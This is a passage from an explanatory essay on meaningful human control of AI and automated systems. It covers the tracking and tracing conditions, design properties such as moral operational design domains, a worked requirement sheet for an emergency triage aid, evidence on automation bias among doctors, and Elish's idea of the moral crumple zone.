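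Even a settled list of reasons may not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. There are good reasons for each, neither is better overall, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and thinks it is common. Suppose a program recommends giving a donated organ to one patient when the reasons would also have justified choosing another. The doctor can truthfully cite the first patient's age or health, but this does not explain why those facts outweighed the ones in the other patient's favour. Designers could have the program make no recommendation in such cases, but it would be much less useful if the cases are frequent. Otherwise, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in.

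### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

"Reason" also has two meanings, and the difference matters to designers. Veluwenkamp (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. Her belief and desire are her *motivating reason*, the one she acts on. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If it is not going to rain, Alida has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. This distinction is separate from the scale of proximal and distal reasons, since people can be wrong about when to turn the wheel as well as about which career to choose.

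Writers who applied the theory to cars and smart homes usually took "reasons" to mean people's intentions, plans and goals, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake because the theory's appeal comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account, which only works with normative reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, because she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

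Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells an automated car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for a car to refuse to take him. Veluwenkamp could answer that people's right to make their own decisions is itself a normative reason that outweighs the others here. But then designers would have to judge when that right prevails, and the car would need far more information about its passengers than most of them would like. Kozlovski discusses a more practical solution: designers state in advance which kinds of reason a car may respond to, and leave out a passenger's purpose in travelling.

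The two readings also lead to different verdicts on an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper. A commander knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it for an unlawful attack that gives her a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons, wrong as they are, and she is plainly culpable. They consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. If the weapon had to track normative reasons, it would seem to fail the tracking condition, since it did not respond to the strong reasons against the attack.

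One possible solution is to treat the commander as part of the human-AI system. She was able to respond to those reasons and chose not to, and Fischer and Ravizza require only the ability. But if the system could satisfy a design requirement through an ability that nobody used, the requirement would not protect anyone from the attack. What makes a person responsible may therefore differ from what makes a system safe, even though the tracking condition serves both purposes.

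Veluwenkamp reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Supporters of the theory have suggested that tracking helps identify who is responsible, because a system is under the control of the people whose reasons it follows. But according to many moral theories, some or all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning they apply to everyone. For a classical utilitarian, the fact that braking would prevent suffering is a reason for the driver, the manufacturer and everyone else. If all reasons are agent-neutral, none belongs to the driver in particular, so knowing that a car follows them does not help identify who is responsible.

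Veluwenkamp sees three ways to respond. Supporters could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many versions of utilitarianism and related theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then need a new justification for the theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracking concern only whether the system responds to good reasons and relevant facts, and to let tracing alone settle who is responsible. This option seems to have the fewest drawbacks. It also leads to the sensible conclusion that the commander is responsible because she understood the weapon and her own role, whether or not the weapon meets the tracking condition.

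### The tracing condition

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what happens with a complex machine must often be traced through many people. Before taking off, a pilot has a duty to check that the aircraft will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he made proper checks and still could not avoid a collision, responsibility may lie with one of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible and not unduly difficult.

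Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Being in a position to understand is enough, so an engineer cannot escape responsibility simply by not reading the test reports.

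A person can understand a system technically without being aware of their own moral role in its use, or the reverse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the military will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No individual in the organisation has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires. When the weapon kills the wrong people, there is a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant to misuse it.

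The same can happen in an office. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager with the final say on hiring, whose company gives him a program that recommends candidates. The program is biased against Black women and does not explain its recommendations, but it is accredited, so Herbert has good grounds to trust it. When he signs the rejection of a qualified applicant, he knows that the decision is officially his but not that it is discriminatory. Requiring a named human to approve every rejection would not have helped, because Herbert was already approving them.

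How much a person must understand is less clear. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner workings, and notes that the theory leaves this open to fit different settings. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that a person's meaningful control increases with their practical skill and theoretical knowledge. The original wording concerns a system's capabilities and effects rather than its code, which suggests that knowing when a system fails matters more than knowing how it calculates. By that standard, Herbert needed to know how the program's recommendations differed between groups of applicants, which someone could have measured without examining its inner workings.

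One such person among hundreds may not be enough. The original condition requires "at least one", to which Santoni de Sio and colleagues add "ideally more". One might do for assigning blame after an accident, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should also ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. A single engineer who understands a hospital's software cannot prevent harm when a nurse sees it fail at three in the morning. Nor can a junior developer who knows that a product is dangerous and feels responsible for it, but has no authority to delay its release. Yet either of them could meet the condition as literally worded. On Kozlovski's stricter reading, the responsible person must have the right training, and the system's design must let that person act on the responsibility.

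The task may also be too much for one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off immediately and how well its operators had been trained. They doubt that commanders could assess all this just because a procedure told them to. In such cases several people need to understand different parts of the system, and each must know which part is theirs, or the organisation will end up like the programmers and commanders.

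### The objection from vagueness

Kozlovski lists the philosopher Scott Robbins among those who have found the concept of meaningful human control vague or contested. Robbins objects that people use the phrase as if its meaning were obvious, although each word can be taken in several ways. "Meaningful" may describe the human, so that only someone with medical training should control a program that reads X-rays. It may describe the control, which is of little use if the person has no time to exercise it. It may also refer to what gives life meaning, such as judgements about beauty or goodness, which people may not want to leave to machines. The "human" could be a designer, an operator, a government or the person about whom a system makes a decision. "Control" could apply to the training data, the system's inputs, its outputs or where people use it.

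Because of this ambiguity, a company could say that humans are in control of its hiring program as long as recruiters can override any recommendation. It could say this even if it had trained the program on decades of biased decisions and rejected applicants had no way to challenge the result.

Robbins also notes that a machine could satisfy the tracking condition without a person taking part in any particular decision, as long as it responded to moral reasons as humans do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this, since they want a theory that covers highly automated systems. But their account also includes the tracing condition, and a machine with excellent moral judgement would still fail it if no one both understood the machine and accepted responsibility for it.

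Santoni de Sio and colleagues respond to the general charge of vagueness by calling the theory "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". It describes the relationship people should have with a system, and engineers, lawmakers and others must then work out what this means for each technology. Santoni de Sio and colleagues have begun to do this for cars, and their work includes a table for scoring how well a system meets the tracing condition. Other researchers have derived four design properties from the theory.

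The reply is fair up to a point. Although the conditions are general, they rule out the grocery agent that ignored an allergy and the weapon that no one person both understood and was accountable for. They protect less well against an organisation that fills in the details to suit itself. A carmaker would find the tracking condition much easier to meet if it counted only its customers' reasons and not pedestrians'. A specification therefore has to state whose reasons count, which of them the system must respond to and how reliably, so that outsiders can dispute those choices. The answers will differ between products. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for instance, that a service robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop, and that an automated car, unlike a military robot, need not be able to comply with the laws of war.

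## Turning the principle into written requirements

Ekelhof (2019) complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that diplomats had taken up meaningful human control although "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Ekelhof argued that an abstract concept is of little use if it ignores the setting in which armed forces have to apply it. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof had found that rival phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" required much the same thing.

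Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found no consensus on how to apply meaningful human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls for override options, operators who understand the situation, human authority over final decisions, and audit trails. These would make sensible headings for a specification, but a tester could not use them to decide whether an override that takes forty seconds is fast enough.

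Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to connect the theory to the specification. Thirteen researchers from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design started from the tracking and tracing conditions, collected ideas for meeting them, and grouped these into four properties that a human-AI system should have. The properties therefore rest on expert discussion, not experiments. In the group's view, a system must have each property to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but having all four may not be enough.

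The group applied the properties to two imaginary products. One is a car that can complete a trip by itself, although its driver must stay alert and take over when it sounds an alarm. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention, and its maker advertises how much it can do alone. The other is a hiring program that scores video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. It was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

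### Where a system can work and where it ought to

Makers of automated cars already write down an *operational design domain*, the set of road types, weather and traffic conditions in which the car can drive itself. Outside that domain, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a *moral operational design domain*, which also states where the system ought to operate. They explain the difference between "can" and "ought" with a hammer, which can injure a person as easily as drive in a nail.

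A team writes this document by describing the places and people the system will encounter, then adding the moral reasons at stake. For the car, these include avoiding crashes, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. For the hiring program, the employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. Teams can find these reasons in past cases, interviews and workshops. The reasons will sometimes conflict, so the team has to specify situations where the system must not be used. For example, the hiring program can score a candidate with partial facial paralysis, but it ought not to, because the score would partly measure the paralysis.

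The system then needs features that keep it inside the domain. Drones use geofencing, which stops them at a boundary on a map, and some aircraft have envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take them beyond safe limits. Moral limits are harder to program. Developers can try to guarantee certain outcomes statistically, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such guarantees may not hold in real use. They leave it to people to decide when a system may go outside its domain and whether to use AI for a task at all.

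Simple if-then rules might help with the cases that a team can foresee. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes rules of this kind that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons. The "if" part states the mission, the place and the way the system will perform its task, and the "then" part states what a person must do. For the hiring program, one rule could be that if a candidate reports a condition that affects speech or facial movement, the program gives no score and a recruiter watches the interview.

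This property fails when a team writes only the technical half, or writes both halves but builds nothing to enforce them. The hiring case also shows a subtler failure, in which the employer wants a more diverse workforce but the program learned what a good employee looks like from current employees. The domain would not have exposed this problem if it had listed "reducing discrimination" as a reason without naming the differences between candidates that must not affect a score.

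### What people and machines need to know about each other

The second property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and limits, and of who is doing what. If the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software has the driver listed as in control, nobody is steering. In the hiring case, the employer and the applicant may mean different things by "teamwork", the program may measure something different again, and the applicant cannot find out which meaning the score reflects.

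Designers first have to decide what information the people and the machine need about each other. A car may need only a pedestrian's position and direction, or it may also need to estimate the pedestrian's age and intentions. These decisions determine which displays, messages and training people need, and which models of human behaviour the machine needs. Developers should check those models against real behaviour. For example, software that infers people's goals from their actions can go wrong because people do not always act in the way that best achieves their goals.

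To work out who needs to know what, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend a method that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) set out in *Coactive Design*. It starts from the ways in which people and robots depend on each other in a shared task, and derives three kinds of requirement:

- *observability*: each can see what it needs to know about the other's state and the task;
- *predictability*: each can rely on what the other will do;
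- *directability*: each can influence what the other does.

The designer breaks the task into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each step requires. A colour code then shows how well each team member could perform the step and how much the others could help. For example, a robot may avoid obstacles by itself but cannot always determine whether it could drive through them. A person could, so the designer chooses to support that help. This means the robot must reliably ask when it cannot determine the answer, the person must be able to see the obstacle, and the person's answer must change what the robot does. An earlier researcher had met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

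Johnson and colleagues used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot from a distance. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team tried to automate the grasping and lifting by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to check it during playback. Playing the recording one step at a time let the operator anticipate a mistake, but the operator could then only abort and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

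In five attempts at the contest's hose task, the team ran 50 of these recordings, half of them without intervention. The operator averaged seven corrections per attempt. Eight recordings failed, and the team recovered each time. It won the contest with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The win is weak evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in skill and software, but the hose task shows how automating a step can remove a check that nobody had written down as a requirement.

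Coactive design works well for shaping the relationship between a machine and its operator. It is less helpful for deciding whose reasons the machine should follow, and someone could use it to build an excellent interface for a hiring program that discriminates.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

Someone who can see what a machine is doing may still lack the means or the permission to change it. For their third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from the human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and his colleagues:

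**ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility**

Ability covers skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to control. Responsibility is what someone must answer for, and only people can bear it. People should therefore have authority only over what they can control, and answer only for what they have authority over. At one point in their practical advice, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that authority should not be smaller than ability, which reverses the first half of the rule. Taken literally, this would give every capable person or machine permission to act.

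The car example breaks the first half of the rule. The driver has full authority to take over at any time, but an alarm that sounds at the last second leaves her unable to use it. Her ability may also decline over months in which she rarely drives. A manager who can reject any of the hiring program's recommendations is in a similar position if he signs them without assessing the candidates. The second half fails when a company makes a recruiter a scapegoat by holding her responsible for an unfair shortlist without letting her change the pass mark.

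Applying the rule produces a table that lists, for each role, what the person must answer for, what they may change, and the skill, information and time they need to change it. The last column leads to requirements for features such as earlier alarms, and for training and staffing levels. It also leads to a fallback for when the person's ability drops, such as a car that slows to a stop if its driver does not respond. The same scrutiny applies to programs, because their ability declines when conditions no longer resemble their training data. Developers can monitor for this decline and reduce a program's authority when it happens.

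Authority can also vary with the stakes. Liu and Xu would let AI decide routine matters alone, require human supervision of its proposals where the risk is moderate, and confine it to a supporting role in high-risk work such as surgery. Metcalfe and van Diggelen (2021), in *Design Considerations for Future Human-AI Ecosystems*, dislike such sharp divisions because people and AI systems keep learning and adapting to each other. They point to prearranged "plays", which set out who does what in a situation and who is responsible for it. Researchers have compared several ways of dividing decisions in simulated triage and firefighting. A specification is better with some division of authority than with none, because testers cannot check an undefined one, and the team can revise it later.

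The rule sets an upper limit on each person's responsibility but no lower limit, so an organisation could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything. Closing this gap requires a record of who has accepted responsibility for what. The rule also ignores what people use their control for. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a drug dealer's attack dog with a well-trained police dog. Both handlers control their animals effectively, but only the police officer's control is meaningful. A moral operational design domain addresses this second gap.

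### Records that link actions to people

The fourth property is that explicit links connect the machine's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a link in each direction. The *forward link* runs from a person to the machine's later actions. Anyone making a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for those consequences. The *backward link* runs from an outcome to the human decisions that led to it, which an investigator should be able to identify readily.

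Each link needs its own record. For the forward link, the employer who sets the hiring program's pass mark could sign a short statement of what the mark is, which groups of applicants it excludes more often, and who agreed to it. For the backward link, the program would log each candidate's score with the software version, the pass mark in force and the name of the person who confirmed any rejection. An investigator could then trace a rejected candidate's complaint to the log, and then to the signed statement.

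The links can also be features. A car that pulls over after recognising an accident could remind the driver of the duty to help the victims. The hiring program could explain a score by linking what the candidate said to the employer's definition of the skill, which might reveal during development that the two did not match.

Without the backward link, tracing fails even if everyone acted responsibly, because nobody can connect the outcome with their decisions. The forward link can fail even when the records are complete. For example, a manager may sign off forty settings in one afternoon without thinking about the applicants. The problem of many hands also arises, since a log kept by one supplier will cover only that supplier's part. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that explicit links may require more than the original tracing condition, but they think outsiders need these links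 to check whether the condition holds.

### From a value to a testable line

Suppose a hospital wants software to help its emergency department with triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A nurse enters each new patient's symptoms and measurements, the software proposes one of five levels of urgency, and the nurse accepts or changes it. The hospital can use the four properties as a guide to what to think about, but it still needs written requirements that a supplier can build to and a tester can check.

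A *values hierarchy* supplies the missing steps. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three levels. At the top are general values, such as safety. Below them are norms, which say what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and at the bottom are design requirements. For the triage aid, one branch might run as follows:

- Value: people remain responsible for patients' safety.
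- Norm: the nurse who signs for a patient's level of urgency can overrule the software in time to affect the patient's care.
- Requirement: when a nurse changes the level, the patient's place in the queue changes within five seconds.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. For example, the draft specification may require the nurse to press "confirm" for every patient. If the purpose is to make nurses stop and think, the team can test whether it does. If the purpose is to give the hospital proof that a human agreed, the button protects the hospital and adds nothing to the nurse's control.

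The requirements a team derives from a value depend on how it understands that value. Van de Poel shows this with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect little data and delete it early. If it means control over one's data, users need a way to choose who sees what and to change those choices later. If it means that information should flow only where the setting makes it appropriate, for example to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must build in those rules. "Control" is just as ambiguous. A team that takes it to mean the power to overrule will specify an override button, while a team that starts from tracking and tracing will also specify an operating domain, training and records.

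A team first has to find out which values are at stake. *Value sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, offers methods for this throughout a design project. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the technology, such as the triage nurse, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it, such as the patient in the waiting room. Friedman and a co-author list 17 methods, including interviews about values, scenarios and prototypes. One method identifies features that most stakeholders want ("value flows"), which designers can usually include, and features that some strongly oppose ("value dams"), which designers can usually avoid.

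Van de Poel warns, however, that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the powerful, and asks teams to examine critically what stakeholders say they value. Calvert adds that value sensitive design does not directly concern systems of control. The hospital can use it to learn that patients care about fairness, but not to determine who should notice when the aid is unfair or who may switch it off.

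Values will also conflict. For example, a lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety equipment. Designers can weigh such values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of them in another acceptable way, or invent something that avoids the conflict. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* illustrates the last approach with Van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde storm barrier in the Netherlands. A planned dam would have protected the land but destroyed a saltwater ecosystem, so engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. For the triage aid, minimums seem the safest choice, because a common scale would let a large gain in speed make up for a loss of control.

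### Who controls what, near the machine and far from it

A list of requirements can still miss people whose decisions shape the system. Calvert offers a way to look for them, based on a review of work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, a comparison with related ideas such as value sensitive design, and consultation with six experts. The review led to nine principles. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. The others are to:

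- distinguish people near the machine from people further away;
- consider the whole system and the connections between its parts;
- apply the concept both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
- keep updating the system and the people in it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how people and machines share or hand over control;
- provide backups in case control fails.

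The last of these was not part of the theory of meaningful human control. Calvert adds it because failures in safety-critical work can be catastrophic.

Calvert then sorts everyone with influence into three layers. The nearest contains the machine, its user and any remote supervisor. The middle layer contains designers, manufacturers and trainers, along with the machine's surroundings. The furthest contains government, regulators and society. A five-part process turns the layers into a diagram of who controls what. The table applies this process to the triage aid.

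| Part of the process | What the team works out | For the triage aid |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-systems | Which people, organisations and technology belong to the system, and how near each is to the machine | Nurse and software; supplier, trainers and emergency department; hospital board, regulator and public |
| Near process | Who can affect the machine while it runs, and how they improve | The nurse can change a proposal, and the shift leader can switch the aid off |
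| Far process | Who can change the design, the training or the rules, and how evaluations reach them | The supplier updates the software, and a hospital committee decides which patients it may assess |
| Tracing | How control passes from each person to the machine, whether they have the knowledge and ability, and who is the backup | A second nurse takes over part of the queue when the first has too little time to check proposals |
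| Tracking | Whose reasons the machine must respond to, and how the team will check that it does | Clinical urgency counts and ability to pay does not; nurses and patients help to choose the test cases |

The diagram helps find gaps, such as a committee that may restrict the aid but never receives its error reports. It also shows where control can change after release. People near the machine learn from experience, as does some software, while people further away make deliberate changes, such as a software update or a new course. Either can reduce control, although Calvert presents both as ways to increase it. For example, a nurse may stop reading proposals after seeing a hundred good ones, and an update may introduce errors that her experience has not prepared her for.

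The process is weakest on tracking. Calvert leaves the details of how a machine responds to human reasons to its technical design, which the framework doesn't cover. A hospital could therefore complete the diagram and still not know whether the aid recognises a heart attack. Calvert offers the framework as guidance for each field to adapt, and has not tested whether teams that use it build better-controlled systems.

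### A requirement sheet for a triage aid

In a brief healthcare example, Calvert suggests that doctors should approve an AI's diagnoses before treatment and that the system should alert them when its confidence is low. It should also be clear whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible. The sheet below rewrites ideas like these as requirements that a tester could mark as passed or failed. The figures are invented for illustration, and a hospital would have to set and justify its own.

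| Requirement | Testable line |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Over three months, patients whom a senior doctor later judges to have been urgent see a doctor at least two minutes sooner, at the median, than in the three months before. |
| Usability | After an hour's training, at least nine in ten nurses can enter a patient, read the proposal and change it within 60 seconds. |
| Acceptance | After four weeks, at least 80 per cent of triage nurses and 80 per cent of a sample of patients are willing for the hospital to keep using the aid. |
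| Control: domain | In 300 test cases outside the agreed domain, including children and major incidents, the aid never proposes a level and always tells the nurse to decide without it. |
| Control: representations | In 100 pairs of cases that differ in one fact, the aid changes its proposal when senior nurses say it should, and only then, in at least 95 pairs. Triage nurses correctly predict what it will do in at least 85. |
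| Control: ability and authority | In a simulated busy hour, nurses correct at least nine in ten planted errors, and every correction changes the patient's place in the queue within five seconds. |
| Control: links | For each of 50 patients chosen at random, an auditor can find out within ten minutes what the aid proposed, which version and settings it used, who made the final decision, and who approved those settings after reading a statement of their risks. |

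The usefulness requirement relies on a senior doctor's later judgement of which patients were urgent. If it relied on the aid's own labels, the measured result could improve just because the aid labelled fewer patients as urgent. Those few would be seen sooner, while others who needed a doctor just as badly would wait.

Major incidents are outside the domain for a moral reason. On an ordinary shift, staff treat the sickest patients first, but after a train crash they may have to give priority to the people they are most likely to save. The software could still rank the patients, but by a standard that no longer applies.

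The pairs of cases test tracking directly. One pair might describe the same patient with and without chest pain, and another the same patient at two addresses. The line needs two figures because the aid might respond to the right facts in ways nurses cannot anticipate, or nurses might be able to predict its output perfectly even though it is wrong.

For ability and authority, the planted errors should include some that the aid makes with high confidence, since no alert will warn the nurse about those. The second half of the line follows Liu and Xu, who insist that when a doctor disputes an AI's conclusion, the system must let the doctor change it, and the change must take effect. A triage aid that recorded the nurse's objection but left the queue unchanged would fail. If nurses cannot catch enough errors in a busy hour, then under Flemisch's rule the hospital must either give them more time,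 better information or more colleagues, or stop holding them responsible for the errors they miss and find someone else who can prevent those errors.

Some of the requirements conflict. Nurses who work fast enough to pass the usability test may miss planted errors, so the team should require the same nurses to pass both tests at the same pace. A single round of testing is also not enough. Metcalfe and van Diggelen put evaluation at the centre of the design process instead of at its end, because users and AI systems keep changing each other. The team should therefore repeat the triage aid's control tests after every software update, and again once nurses have had months to get used to the aid.

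The sheet also contains decisions that testing cannot settle. Letting nurses miss one planted error in ten means accepting that some real patients will wait too long. Choosing that figure has moral consequences, so the forward link applies to whoever chooses it too, and the hospital should record their name and reasons next to the figure.

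## When a human supervisor is present but lacks control

The triage sheet requires nurses to correct at least nine in ten planted errors during a busy hour. Experiments with doctors suggest this target is demanding. A person with full formal power to overrule a machine can still miss its mistakes, for reasons that have little to do with carelessness.

### Why a veto may not give control

The supervisor may have too little time. Cummings (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, notes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that even a person paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which is one reason some defences against incoming rockets fire without human approval. A longer deadline can also be too short if the supervisor must first work out what is happening.

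A supervisor who has time to act can still lack control without the necessary information. In 1994, American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, because the pilots mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. The pilots decided to fire, and either could have refused, but neither knew the helicopters were American.

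A supervisor's attention also fades. Baum and colleagues describe monitoring as the hardest part of supervision to sustain, because people's minds wander and they get used to odd readings. A reliable machine makes this worse. Organisations adopt AI systems only if they perform very well, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out, so the overseer is looking for errors that rarely occur.

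People may also defer to the machine even when they are alert and well informed, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This is the reverse of the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied. The same person could plausibly show both, trusting a program too much until it makes a visible mistake and too little afterwards.

Finally, some supervisors have no real authority to refuse. A benefits officer may have an "override" button but be judged on how many cases they close per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as genuine only if reviewers can overrule the machine without damaging their careers. Designers need to identify the problem before they choose a remedy, because extra training would not help this officer and a promise of job security would not have helped the F-15 pilots.

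### Doctors who could overrule the machine

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence, because doctors are trained to make their own judgements and researchers can check their answers against a correct one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 19.8 per cent of the time, the middle group 24.8 per cent and the most experienced 45.5 per cent.

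The researchers used a made-up AI system and had it give wrong suggestions far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Their results therefore indicate how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a reader, not how often real products mislead one. Experience helped, but even experienced readers got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

Training people to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the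 cases. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The study was small, and the doctors worked from written cases, without a patient who might have contradicted the chatbot.

A supervisor's skill may also decline. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain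 part of the fall. If the effect is real, these doctors may be less able to notice what the software misses.

Human review can pass on a machine's bias as well as its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in people's decisions. If an agency added human reviewers to make such a score fairer, the reviewers could end up approving decisions that are just as unfair.

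Reviewers can make a good system less accurate. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches half of those errors but also reverses 2 per cent of the correct decisions. She removes 5 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 25. She would reduce the total only if she reversed fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats good oversight as reducing both the risk from the AI and the risk from the people who intervene. A hospital that measures only the errors its reviewers catch will miss the ones they introduce. A simple count of errors can also mislead, because preventing one death may justify causing twenty short delays.

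### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame for events they had limited control over.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which cut off a backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

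Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did make the accident worse, but designers had decided what the control room would display, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the shutdown.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people aboard, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped its stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed, making the correction seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty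 seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned much further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, as they did before software flew most of the journey. Elish objects that engineers and regulators have moved control away from pilots without moving responsibility with it. Flemisch's rule of ability, authority and responsibility forbids this mismatch.

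Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error that implied it had not, so the technician delivered another. The press and the courts focused on the software and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months establishing the cause, and because the technicians could detect the fault only when patients complained of pain. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and they had some visible chance to prevent it.

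A few famous accidents cannot show how common this pattern is, and Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability. Simulation studies of automated driving at Delft give the idea some experimental support. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics professor David Abbink says people in these studies held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable.

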